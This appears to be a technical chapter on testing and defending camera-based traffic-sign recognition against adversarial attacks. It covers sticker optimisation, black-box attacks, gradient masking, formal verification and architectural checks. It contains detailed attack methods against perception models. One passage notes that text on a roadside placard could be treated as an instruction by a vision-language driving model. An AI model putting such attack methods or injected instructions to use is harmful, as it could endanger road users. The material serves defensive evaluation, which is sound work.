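AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of Auto-PGD. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and the other uses a loss based on differences between class scores and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model withstands all four attacks.

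Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test and by 2022 covered more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Researchers still use AutoAttack. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) applies it to 1,024 images per model.

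AutoAttack is a basic check of the sign recogniser and can't replace a test of the requirement. It makes slight changes across the whole image, whereas a sticker changes only the area it covers. It also targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which may not include the dangerous ones. For a "30" sign, the tester should target every speed limit of 50 or more.

### Stickers that work from more than one viewpoint

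A pattern that PGD computes for one photograph usually stops working when the camera moves. To make a sticker that survives an approach, the tester optimises it over many views at once:

$$\min_{p} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f_\theta(A(x_k, p, v_k)),\, t\big)$$

The function $A$ pastes the pattern $p$ onto the sign in image $x_k$ under viewing conditions $v_k$: distance, angle, brightness, blur and the printer's colour shift. The target $t$ is the wrong answer, here "80". In expectation over transformation, the program draws $K$ new sets of conditions at each step, averages the gradients and adjusts the pattern.

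The test conditions must match those in the requirement. Image resolution limits what an attacker can achieve at a distance. In the image from a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, a round 60-centimetre sign at 80 metres is about 12 pixels wide. A sticker on 10% of the sign's face covers an area of about 12 pixels at that distance and nearly 200 at 20 metres. Fine patterns therefore can't work from far away, and a test that uses only large, sharp crops of signs will overstate the danger.

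Simulated printing and lighting are also approximations. Before relying on a few thousand simulated trials, the team should print perhaps 20 of the stickers and photograph them outdoors. If 30% succeed in simulation but only 5% succeed when printed, the simulation needs to be improved.

### Attacks on a sealed unit

A query-based attack treats the unit as a black box. Square Attack changes a randomly placed square of the image, keeps the change if the score for the correct class falls, and repeats. It needs confidence values, which this unit sends over the vehicle network. If the unit reported only the class, the tester could start from an image the unit already misclassifies and move it step by step towards the original image, keeping the classification wrong. This generally takes more queries. The unit combines several frames, so each query is a short clip. At two seconds per query, 10,000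 queries take about five and a half hours.

For a transfer attack, the tester trains a substitute model on public photographs of signs, optimises a sticker against it and tests the sticker on the real unit. Optimising against several substitutes with different designs usually helps, because a pattern that fools all of them relies less on the quirks of any one model. The tester can also use part of the query budget to label training images with the unit's outputs, which makes the substitute behave more like the unit.

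A failed transfer attack is weak evidence that the unit is robust unless the substitute model was good. The tester should record how often the substitute agrees with the unit on ordinary images and how often the stickers fool the substitute. If they fool it only 20% of the time, the optimisation failed before the stickers were tried on the unit.

### Checking that the evaluation is sound

An attack program can fail against a model that isn't robust. The most common reason is gradient masking, which can arise with cross-entropy loss. For a model with two classes, the gradient of this loss contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the right class. If the right class's score is 5 points higher than the other's, $1-p$ is about 0.007, which is small but usable. Multiplying all scores by ten leaves the model's decisions unchanged but increases the lead to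 50 points. Then $1-p$ is about $2\times10^{-22}$, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds $p$ to 1, so the gradient becomes zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

Results for four of the models that Croce and Hein tested illustrate masking. Each figure is the percentage of small colour photographs that the model still classified correctly when each pixel value could change by about 8/255.

| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, score differences | FAB | Square Attack | All four combined | Original paper |
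|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| B | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| C | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| D | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

The results for model A look sound. The three gradient attacks give similar results, and the query-based attack, which has less information, does worse. On model B, the cross-entropy attack finds almost no adversarial examples because the gradients vanish. On model C, an attack that doesn't use gradients beats every attack that does, which should never happen if the gradients are useful. A supplier who tested model D only with the usual loss could report 89.5% robust accuracy, although the model's actual robust accuracy is zero.

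The following checks are cheap and belong before the main run.

| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Let the attacker change every pixel freely | Accuracy falls to zero |
| Double the iterations and the starting points | The result hardly changes |
| Replace the optimised change with random noise of the same size | The model makes far fewer errors |
| Run a query-based attack on the same images | It does no better than the gradient attacks |
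| Run the same code on an undefended model | The model fails on nearly every image |

Automating the diagnosis is harder. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes an open-source test framework that treats an average gradient size above 0.1 as a sign of masking. This seems backwards for models like B, whose gradients are close to zero. One of the two models the framework flagged also appears in Croce and Hein's results, where accuracy is 43% to 46% under the gradient attacks and 53% under Square Attack, the pattern of a model without masking. The framework also compares white-box with black-box results, which is a more useful signal.

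Gradient masking also arises by accident. When the supplier rounds the model's weights and intermediate values to 8 bits, the output changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The tester should compute the attack on the model before rounding, then run the altered images through the version that ships.

### Random defences and input cleaning

Some defences add randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient from a single pass then mostly reflects that pass's random draw. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step, and robust accuracy fell more than 10 points below the published figure in seven of nine cases. In the worst case it fell from 47.6% to 9.9%. Evaluation also needs repeated draws, and Talluri suggests at least 50, because the model can classify an image correctly on one pass and still fail on others.

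Diffusion-based purification shows how long such an error can last. The defence adds noise to the incoming image, then uses an image-generating model to remove it in many small steps. This is intended to remove the attacker's change as well. The classifier receives only the cleaned image.

To attack this defence properly, the tester needs gradients through the whole cleaning process. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that computing them often takes too much memory to be practical, so most evaluations used an approximation that skips the defence's own gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds that gradients vanish or explode over so many steps, that the process is highly random, and that AutoAttack fails against these defences for reasons like these. It processes the steps in segments to save memory.

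In 2025 Kassis and colleagues published DiffBreak, which computes the gradients and samples the randomness correctly. Talluri reports that purification collapsed under it, even when the defence cleaned each image several times and took a majority vote. Talluri also reports that a separate team confirmed the result. *TARO* (2026) repeated DiffBreak's strongest attack on two standard purifiers, and both fell to 0.0% robust accuracy. The test used only 64 images, but the true figure is still very unlikely to exceed 5%.

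The attack in that test makes smooth, large-scale changes that look natural, whereas the defence's developers had mostly claimed robustness to small changes in every pixel. This difference and better gradients both contributed to the zero result. A defence for road signs still needs to withstand smooth changes, since shadows and projected light produce them too. *TARO* proposes its own purifier, which resisted the attack better, but this is a weak test because the attack was designed before the purifier existed.

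A supplier who offers input cleaning as a defence should therefore show results from an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the cleaning step. Building such an attack takes an expert's time, but language-model agents may soon do much of the work. In a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, cited by Talluri, the best agent broke 75% of defences presented as simplified exercises but 13% of defences in the original research code. Current agents are much more capable, so these figures probably understate what an attacker can now automate.

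### Running the attacks and reporting the worst case

The team freezes the model, records its hash and selects images that the model classifies correctly without an attack. The team then runs the quick attacks first. If PGD makes the model misclassify 700 of 1,000 images, the team has to run the slower attacks on only the other 300.

Suppose a transfer attack succeeds on 60 of 1,000 approaches to a "30" sign and a query-based attack on 90, with 40 in common. An attacker who owns a unit can try both and use whichever works, so the success rate to report is 110 in 1,000, or 11%, rather than the 7.5% average. Combining attacks also lowered Model C's accuracy, from 20.4% under the strongest single attack to 18.5% under all four. The report should combine only attacks that fit the same specification, because adding white-box successes to this figure would fail the unit for a threat that the requirement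 excludes.

Averages hide even more when the attacks make different kinds of change. Talluri took ten RobustBench models trained to withstand small changes to every pixel. The framework also attacked them under other budgets, such as a limit on the sum of all changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels. Robust accuracy averaged over the budgets was 12.3 points below the leaderboard-style score, and accuracy under the worst budget was 23.5 points below it. (The abstract gives 23.5 as the gap between average and worst case, but that gap was 11.2.) The size of these drops depends on how much change each budget allows, and there is no natural way to match budgets for different kinds of change.

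An earlier benchmark by Dai and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths, and Talluri reports that worst-case robustness fell below random guessing. The sign recogniser's report should therefore list the results for stickers, projected light and changes to the whole image separately, with the worst first.

### Sorting the failures

The team needs to replay every successful attack on the version that ships, because some will depend on a detail of the laboratory software. It then checks that the sticker used only permitted changes. Attacks that fail either check are errors in the test.

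A plain grey sticker of the same size and in the same place as the adversarial one is a useful control. If the unit also misreads the sign with the grey sticker, the weakness is to ordinary occlusion, and testers should report it to the engineers who work under ISO 21448.

The remaining cases differ in severity because not every misreading achieves the attacker's goal. Grouping the serious cases by sign class, distance and light often suggests a cause. If nearly all of them happen at dusk, for instance, the training data may contain few signs photographed at dusk. The team keeps each confirmed case as a regression test for later versions. If it trains on those images, it must not count them as evidence of improvement, because the model may have memorised them.

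### Proofs instead of attacks

Even a well-designed attack can miss inputs that a model gets wrong. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at 260 chosen points and right answers nearby. They then ran AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each. For 206 of the 260 points, neither attack found a wrong answer. However, developers do not deliberately train sign recognisers to make such errors.

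Formal verification tries to close the gap. For one input $x$ with right answer $y$, a verifier tries to prove that

$$f_y(x+\delta) > f_i(x+\delta) \quad \text{for every } \delta \in \Delta \text{ and every } i \ne y$$

where $f_i$ is the model's score for class $i$. The proof covers all permitted changes, including those that no attack program would try. It covers only this input and this $\Delta$, so a certificate for one photograph of a sign does not extend to the next frame.

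Most verifiers calculate with ranges. For example, suppose a neuron doubles its first input and subtracts its second. If the first input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier calculates such ranges layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the verifier has proved that the network chooses the right class for every input in the starting ranges. The ranges grow looser with each layer, so the verifier often has to split the problem into smaller cases, and it may run out of time.

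Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compare 13 such tools. These are some results of the winner, α,β-CROWN:

| Task | Network | Permitted change | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General photographs | 138 million parameters | From one pixel to all pixels | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Object detection | Reduced YOLO, images of 52 by 52 pixels | Small changes to the image | 66 | 0 | 72 |
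| German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, most of them binary | All pixels, by up to 1 to 15 units | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 parameters | Mainly shifts in some sensor readings | 45 | 17 | 62 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine whether a verifier can handle it. The largest network in the table had a perfect score, though on only 18 questions, while there were no proofs for three traffic-sign networks a hundredth of its size. Two of those three classify more than 95% of ordinary German signs correctly. The traffic-sign networks use binary weights to save computing power, which creates jumps that are hard to verify. The indoor task involves a moving camera, as a car does, but its movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre, so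 a certificate for an 80-metre approach is still a very long way off.

The last row is encouraging for the plant detector. The networks in that row are small and read series of sensor data, and some questions allow changes to only a few readings, much as if an attacker controlled two sensors. Seven tools answered all 62 questions. An integrator could ask for a similar proof that the anomaly score stays above the threshold during a given incident. This works for detectors built as neural networks, but only two of the 11 detectors compared earlier were built that way.

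Training a network to be certifiable also reduces its accuracy. On small colour photographs, one network trained this way classified 57% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 35% against changes of 8/255. For changes of 2/255, the figures were 84% and 66%.

Like other programs, verifiers have bugs. Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers on networks in which they had planted wrong answers. Three of them, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou, wrongly reported having proved that some of these answers did not exist. The first two used the same library, which treated two settings of an averaging layer as always equal and computed wrong ranges without warning when they differed. The library's developers have fixed this bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown.

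The competition has since adopted tasks of this kind. Every such task in the 2025 edition had a counterexample (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), so a claimed proof probably meant a bug. The 2026 edition also caught invalid refutations, which are less dangerous than false proofs. One new tool produced 955 of them, out of 1,135 wrong or missing results in total, and its developer blames a late bug in writing out counterexamples.

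One result from 2026 still deserves suspicion. ACT, a tool that placed tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 questions about small vision transformers, while the winner proved 123. The organisers deducted no points, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so few cases could expose a false proof. Marabou also reported a perfect score on this benchmark in 2023, which turned out to be unsound.

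A team that relies on certificates should run two independent verifiers and test both on some cases with known wrong answers. Building an independent verifier is getting easier. Two researchers wrote vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it had no wrong results. The proof must also cover the exact file that ships. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for counterexamples that hold only within a tolerance of 0.0001, because different software computes slightly different outputs for the same model. Rounding a model to 8 bits usually changes its outputs by much more than that.

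Randomised smoothing gives a statistical certificate and works for networks of any size. The system classifies many copies of the image, each with fresh random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and returns the most common answer. If the true share of that answer is at least $p$, with $p$ above one half, no change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and 1,000 copies that all agree, $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and $R$ is about 0.62.

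That is enough to cover faint noise, such as a change of 0.011 to every value in an image of 32 by 32 pixels. It isn't enough to meet the sticker requirement, because changing a single pixel value from black to white is already a change of size 1. Smoothing would also require the camera unit to run its model 1,000 times per frame.

### Object detectors, lidar and driving models with language

Most of the results above come from classifiers that output one label per image. The first model in the camera unit is a detector, which proposes many boxes and scores each one. Even the reduced YOLO in the competition produces 845 boxes for a tiny image. PGD works on a detector once the tester defines a loss over all the relevant boxes, but AutoAttack's loss functions require a single list of class scores. Besides changing a sign's class, an attacker can hide a sign or make one appear where there is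 none, and each type of attack needs its own success criterion.

A detector meets the competition's criterion if at least one box still identifies the object, so a model could pass while also reporting a false sign beside the real one. Testers should also attack the detector and the classifier together, because a sticker that shifts the detected box changes the crop the classifier receives.

A lidar model takes a cloud of points instead of pixels, so the permitted set $\Delta$ still applies but contains different changes. An attacker can move, add or remove points by placing an object on the road or firing laser pulses at the sensor, but every point must lie on a line that the sensor could actually measure. Limits on these changes make sense in centimetres, not in pixel values such as 8/255. Many lidar models first sort the points into grid cells, a step without useful gradients, so checks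 for gradient masking matter at least as much as they do for images.

Some newer driving models use a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and produces a description, a decision or a planned path. Gradient attacks still work through the image input. The output may vary between runs, so the rules for random defences apply. Text in the scene is another route of attack, since the model could treat the words on a roadside placard as an instruction. A test limited to small pixel changes would miss this attack. Talluri cites work by Wu and colleagues, which found that agents combining images and language have systematic weaknesses in how they link words to parts of an image.

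Certificates for such models are not yet feasible. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition had at most 76,000 parameters, while vision-language models typically have billions. Transfer attacks may become easier if a supplier builds on a public image encoder, because the attacker can download the same encoder and optimise a pattern on it. The specification for such a model should therefore assume the attacker has white-box access to every public part.

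## Choosing defences and fitting them into the design

In the earlier example, attacks succeeded on 11% of approaches to a "30" sign, but the requirement allows less than 5%. The supplier can train a more robust model or filter the camera image before it reaches the model. The car maker can add an independent check, monitor the unit and fall back to a safe state, or remove the function that makes a misread sign dangerous. Researchers have studied the measures inside the model most closely, but those outside it usually protect the car better.

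### Training a more robust model

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training makes the loss small on the images as they are, while adversarial training makes it small on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, the outer minimum is training, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples. For each batch of images, the program runs perhaps ten steps of PGD and then updates the parameters on the altered images. Each PGD step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training takes roughly 11 times as much computing in total. The finished model runs as fast in the car as one trained the ordinary way.

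A common variant, TRADES, keeps the loss on the unaltered image and adds a penalty when an attack changes the model's output:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of class probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily training weights robustness against accuracy. *SORA* (2026) uses $\beta = 6$ for small photographs, following the method's inventors. The supplier still has to check for gradient masking, because Talluri reports that TRADES causes it under some settings.

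Both methods reduce ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared published robust models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the images and the changes the attacker was allowed to make to them. The most robust model on the most popular benchmark classifies 93.6% of images correctly without an attack and 75.3% under attack, so an attacker still succeeds on many images.

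A better training method can make a model robust with less loss of ordinary accuracy. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) covers two models that recognise a location from a photograph. When the loss was limited to five points, plain adversarial training produced no usable robust version of either model, while the anchored method reached 47% and 55% robust accuracy. Plain training eventually overtook the anchored method, but only after losing 13 to 14 points of ordinary accuracy.

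The protection also depends heavily on the attacks used in training. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on a small object detector of the kind used in driving. The attack percentages below are success rates. Ordinary performance is measured by mAP50, a detection score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and false detections.

| Defence | Patch on stop sign | Smooth patch on stop sign | Patch on car | Ordinary performance | Processing time |
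|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 37.5% | 91.3% | 0.562 | 1 |
| Adversarial training on stop-sign patches | 19.0% | 9.3% | 61.4% | 0.539 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 75.1% | 36.0% | 89.5% | 0.537 | 6.7 |
| LGS, which smooths busy regions | 52.1% | 41.4% | 64.8% | 0.472 | 1.1 |
| SAC, which finds and covers patches | 72.8% | 37.5% | 64.4% | 0.558 | 5.6 |
| ObjectSeeker, which masks parts of the image | 65.1% | 28.7% | 91.3% | 0.557 | 96.6 |
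| AdROD-I, ten randomly varied detectors | 19.5% | 15.3% | 24.7% | 0.541 | 13.1 |

Adversarial training works very well on stop signs here and adds no computation at runtime, but patches on cars still succeed 61% of the time. A supplier who trains only on printed stickers shouldn't claim protection against projected light. RobustDet combines adversarial training with filters that adjust according to whether an image seems adversarial, but *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that it still scores at least 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones.

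Retraining is an even weaker remedy for backdoors. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), a backdoor in a classifier for German traffic signs still worked on 75% to 84% of attempts after one fine-tuning defence. Under another defence, it worked on up to 71% of attempts with only 0.5% of the training data poisoned.

### Filtering the input

A filter either alters the whole image to try to destroy the attacker's pattern, or tries to find the patch and cover it. In the table, JPEG compression slows the detector down and barely helps against large visible patches. LGS takes little compute, but it lowers ordinary performance by nine points, and an attacker can get around it with a smooth pattern. SAC did not help with stop signs, but it cut one attack on traffic lights from 44% to 6%, because that patch had the square, noisy look that SAC was built to find. Cleaning images with a diffusion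 model has already failed against adaptive attacks.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defences for pedestrian detection, using 94 kinds of patch. The detectors' average precision for people was 31% under attack without a defence. The three best filters, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76%. NutNet took 71 milliseconds per image, which is longer than two frames at 30 frames per second, and PAD took about 30 seconds.

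Adaptive attacks got past most of the filters in this benchmark, and SAC was especially easy to defeat, but PAD resisted them. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its large segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to compute, and another filter's resistance to its randomness. Neither explanation is reassuring, because diffusion-based cleaning seemed robust for the same two reasons until someone wrote a better attack.

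Certified masking gives a guarantee instead. PatchCleanser, one such method, classifies the image repeatedly, blacking out a different square each time. The squares overlap so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. If all the answers agree, the program returns that answer. If one mask gives a different answer, the program keeps that mask and tries a second one in every position. If the different answer never changes, the first mask probably covered the patch, so the program returns that answer. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer. With 36 masks, there are 666 combinations of one or two. If the model classifies the clean image correctly under all 666, no patch that fits under one mask can change the result.

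Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that this masking defence fails on road signs with an ordinary model. A mask over the digits makes "30", "50" and "80" look the same, and the defence certified only 4.8% of images. After the researchers trained the model on masked signs, it certified 60.0%.

For detectors, defences with guarantees still perform much worse than those without. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that one certified method, DetectorGuard, reduces ordinary performance by less than 1%. But in a test with one patch, Zheng and colleagues measured 69% average precision for DetectorGuard and 87% for NutNet, which offers no guarantees.

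### Independent checks in the architecture

The failure rates above are one reason to use architectural measures. A hardened model still relies on one image, so when the sticker fools it, nothing else stops the wrong answer from reaching the accelerator. Checking the answer against separate information doesn't affect the model's ordinary accuracy. The check also keeps working after the supplier retrains the model, and engineers can test most of it with conventional methods. However, it has to be part of the design from early on. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, recommend starting machine learning work in the concept phase instead of treating the model as a software unit. A car maker that waits until the model arrives may find that it doesn't output what the check needs.

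For the sign recogniser, the second source could be the map, since radar can't read the number on a sign. The speed control could raise the car's speed only when the sign and the map agree, and otherwise keep the lower limit until the driver confirms the higher one. A sticker that makes the recogniser read too high a limit then succeeds only where the map's limit is also too high. The map and its update channel become assets in the TARA, because an attacker may now target them.

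In the water plant, the second source can be a physical calculation. If 20 cubic metres an hour flow into a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres and 15 flow out, the level must rise by half a metre an hour. To go unnoticed, an attacker who freezes the level reading also has to falsify a flow reading, and then every other reading that depends on that flow. This check needs no training data, so poisoning can't weaken it.

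A neural network that combines sensors can still perform much worse when only one of them is attacked. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, attacked five networks that combine camera and radar data, one sensor at a time. Moderate vertical blur, which an attacker can cause by aiming sound at a camera's stabiliser, cut one detector's score by 24%, while removing 70% of the radar points cut it by only 3%. The blur also increased one distance estimator's average error about fivefold, although its radar input was intact. The networks rely mainly on the camera and use radar to refine the result, so the radar improves accuracy but gives little protection against attacks on the camera.

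Attackers can also target several sensors at once. *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a 3D-printed object shaped to deceive camera and lidar together, and another kind of object that fools camera, lidar and radar. In *Agent-OBJ* (2026), a single plausible-looking object degraded both camera-only detectors and detectors that combine camera and lidar. *AdvMTO* (2026) also takes past frames into account when designing the object, so that the attack still works on detectors that use those frames.

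This objection is strong for obstacles, because one physical object reflects light, laser pulses and radar waves all at once. It is much weaker for the map check, since a sticker has no effect on a database. The protection depends on whether one action by the attacker can make both sources fail, and the number of sensors is a poor guide to that. Even where a joint attack is possible, it usually requires more knowledge and equipment, which lowers its feasibility rating. The TARA is used to decide whether the attack is still feasible enough to matter.

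Voting among several models is the weakest form of redundancy, because models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) combines three sign classifiers. They lost little accuracy under a simple one-step attack, but PGD, a multi-step attack, lowered one classifier's accuracy by 47 points. Voting helps only if the image that fools one classifier doesn't also fool the other two.

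AdROD, the last row in the table, makes shared failure less likely by varying the models at random. For every frame, a small network generates changes to the detector's weights, and each version of the detector gets an image with its pixels shuffled in blocks. The attacker can know the whole design but not the random numbers. In Wu and colleagues' own outdoor test, AdROD cut the attack success rate to 2.5%. On footage from an independent vehicle security challenge, the reduction was smaller, from 72% to 22% with one patch and from 76% to 31% with another. In the laboratory, an adaptive attack raised the attack success rate only from 19.5% to 25.7%. AdROD addresses attacks on real objects but does not defend against fake signs.

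Remembering earlier readings of a sign helps because stickers rarely work from every distance. In the same outdoor test, the patch had no effect at 12 to 20 metres and worked every time at four to eight metres. A recogniser that read "30" from afar and "80" close up should flag the change as suspect. Some production cars keep detected signs in memory. Memory doesn't help if the sticker works from the first frame.

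### Monitors and safe states

A monitor watches the system in operation and triggers a response. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), one monitor checks for inconsistencies between perception models and removes the model that disagrees from the combined result. A second monitor detects unfamiliar scenes and records them for retraining. A conventional perception program without machine learning can take over if needed. The recordings are useful, but an attacker could stage scenes to get them into the training data, so they need the same provenance controls as any other data.

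A runtime monitor needs a fallback that works once it is triggered. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined the simulated drives that failed despite its monitor. In most of them, the fallback had already activated but couldn't recover the situation in dense traffic. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that proofs about when to switch to an emergency stop are hard to apply to the real dynamics of a fast-moving car.

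The sign recogniser has an easy fallback, because a car can drive safely without reading signs. The car can ignore the camera, keep the last confirmed speed limit and tell the driver. For the plant, the fallback should be a separate controller that stops the pump when chemical dosing reaches a fixed limit, whatever the detector reports.

### Removing the function

The most reliable way to reduce the risk is to give the model less authority. If the car only displays the sign and the driver has to press a button to accept a higher limit, a sticker alone cannot make the car accelerate. This adds no computing time and needs no attack tests to justify it. *Use of Vehicle Cyber Engineering (VCE) testbeds to develop AI Safety enhancements* (Zachos and Seifert, 2025) describes a related idea in ISO/TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety that classifies AI partly by how a system uses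 it.

Having drivers press a button is less convenient, and the car maker gives up a feature that a competitor may still offer. Drivers may also get used to pressing the button without looking. A sensible compromise is to automate only what the second source confirms, which means the car maker still needs the map check.

### A worked choice for the sign recogniser

Suppose the supplier offers certified masking with the numbers that Saxena and colleagues measured on 2,000 German sign images:

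| Version | Correct without attack | Correct under patch attack | Model runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 99.2% | 76.6% | 1 |
| Trained on masked signs, no masking in use | 97.9% | 80.7% | 1 |
| Trained on masked signs, masking in use | 93.7% | 85.7% | 36 to 666 |

The full defence adds 5.5 errors per 100 ordinary signs and prevents 9.1 per 100 attacked ones. Let $q$ be the share of signs under attack, $H_a$ the average harm from an error under attack, and $H_o$ the average harm from an ordinary error. The defence reduces total harm only if

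$$q \cdot 0.091 \cdot H_a > (1-q) \cdot 0.055 \cdot H_o$$

If both kinds of error were equally harmful, attackers would have to target about 38% of all signs before the defence paid off. At more realistic frequencies, an error under attack has to be far worse than an ordinary one:

| Share of signs under attack | Break-even ratio of harms, $H_a/H_o$ |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,000 |
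| 1 in 1,000,000 | 600,000 |

The ratio can be large because most ordinary errors are harmless. Either the next frame corrects them or the misread limit is lower than the real one. Suppose one ordinary error in 1,000 would make the car speed up dangerously, compared with one in two under attack, and the attacker picks places where speeding is ten times as harmful. The ratio is then 5,000, and the defence prevents more harm than it causes if attackers target more than about one sign in 8,300. If they target one in a million, it causes roughly 120 times as much harm as it prevents.

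These inputs are guesses. The ordinary error rate especially needs measuring over a car's whole approach to a sign, because scattered errors partly cancel out. But if one sign in a million is attacked, the guesses would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 to justify the defence. A car maker with no evidence of attacks in the field should probably decline it, unless the map check is impossible.

The measured gain is also less certain than the loss. Saxena and colleagues computed the patches against the model without masking, so an attacker who plans for the masks may do better. Only the 60.0% certified accuracy holds whatever the attacker tries, and only for a single square patch covering 2.4% of the image. The requirement allows stickers on 10% of the sign's face, which is about 8% of the image when a round sign fills it.

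The defence in the middle row of the first table seems to offer a better trade-off. It loses 1.3 points and gains 4.1, needs only one model run, and was tested with patches aimed directly at that model. But on a smaller network, the same training lowered accuracy under attack from 76.1% to 70.0%. The researchers trained each version only once, so the supplier should repeat the comparison with several seeds before choosing.

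The map check compares well with either. If the map wrongly supports the attacker's false limit at 1% of signs, attacks on the ordinary model succeed about 0.23% of the time across all signs, instead of 23.4%, and ordinary accuracy stays at 99.2%. But an attacker who finds out where the map is out of date can still succeed 23.4% of the time at those signs. The average overstates the protection against such an attacker, so the car maker should correct old map entries quickly.

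### Defences that create hazards

A safety engineer has to treat every defence as a new component that can fail. The worst case in the published tests is PAD, a filter that removes adversarial patches from images. When Zheng and colleagues tested it on photographs of printed patches, it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them too. If it removed a pedestrian, it would create the hazard that the detector is meant to prevent.

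Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms across a fleet. If a million cars each pass 50 signs a day and a monitor wrongly raises an alarm at 0.1% of them, the fleet gets 50,000 false alarms a day. If one sign in a million is under attack and the monitor detects 90% of attacks, it also raises 45 real alarms a day, or about one in every 1,100 alarms. Braking hard at every alarm would cause more accidents than the attacks, while ignoring the sign and keeping the current speed limit would cause almost none. Whether the monitor is useful or dangerous therefore depends on how the car responds to an alarm.

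*RESCUE* (2026), a paper on monitors for robots, evaluates an alarm together with the response it triggers. It uses the false-alarm rate measured on new data instead of the rate the designer aimed for. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) counts the performance lost through a monitor's interventions as an "availability cost". A car maker should set a limit on that loss before it tunes the monitor, or the security team will keep lowering the alarm threshold.

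Added processing time also affects safety. On the Jetson AGX Xavier, an older embedded computer from Nvidia, AdROD's always-on version cut detection speed from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second. At that speed, the detector produces about 31 detection results instead of 385 as a car approaches a sign from 80 metres away at 50 km/h. A second version runs one detector until a tracked object suddenly disappears for three frames, then starts the others. It runs at 68.7 frames per second in normal traffic and averages 13.9 under attack.

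The faster version can be less safe at low frame rates. In simulated approaches to a stop sign at 40 km/h, it missed more signs when perception ran at only five to ten frames per second, because it had too little time to track the sign first. The always-on version missed none, even at those rates. Teams should therefore compare defences by how the car behaves at the frame rate its own computer can sustain.

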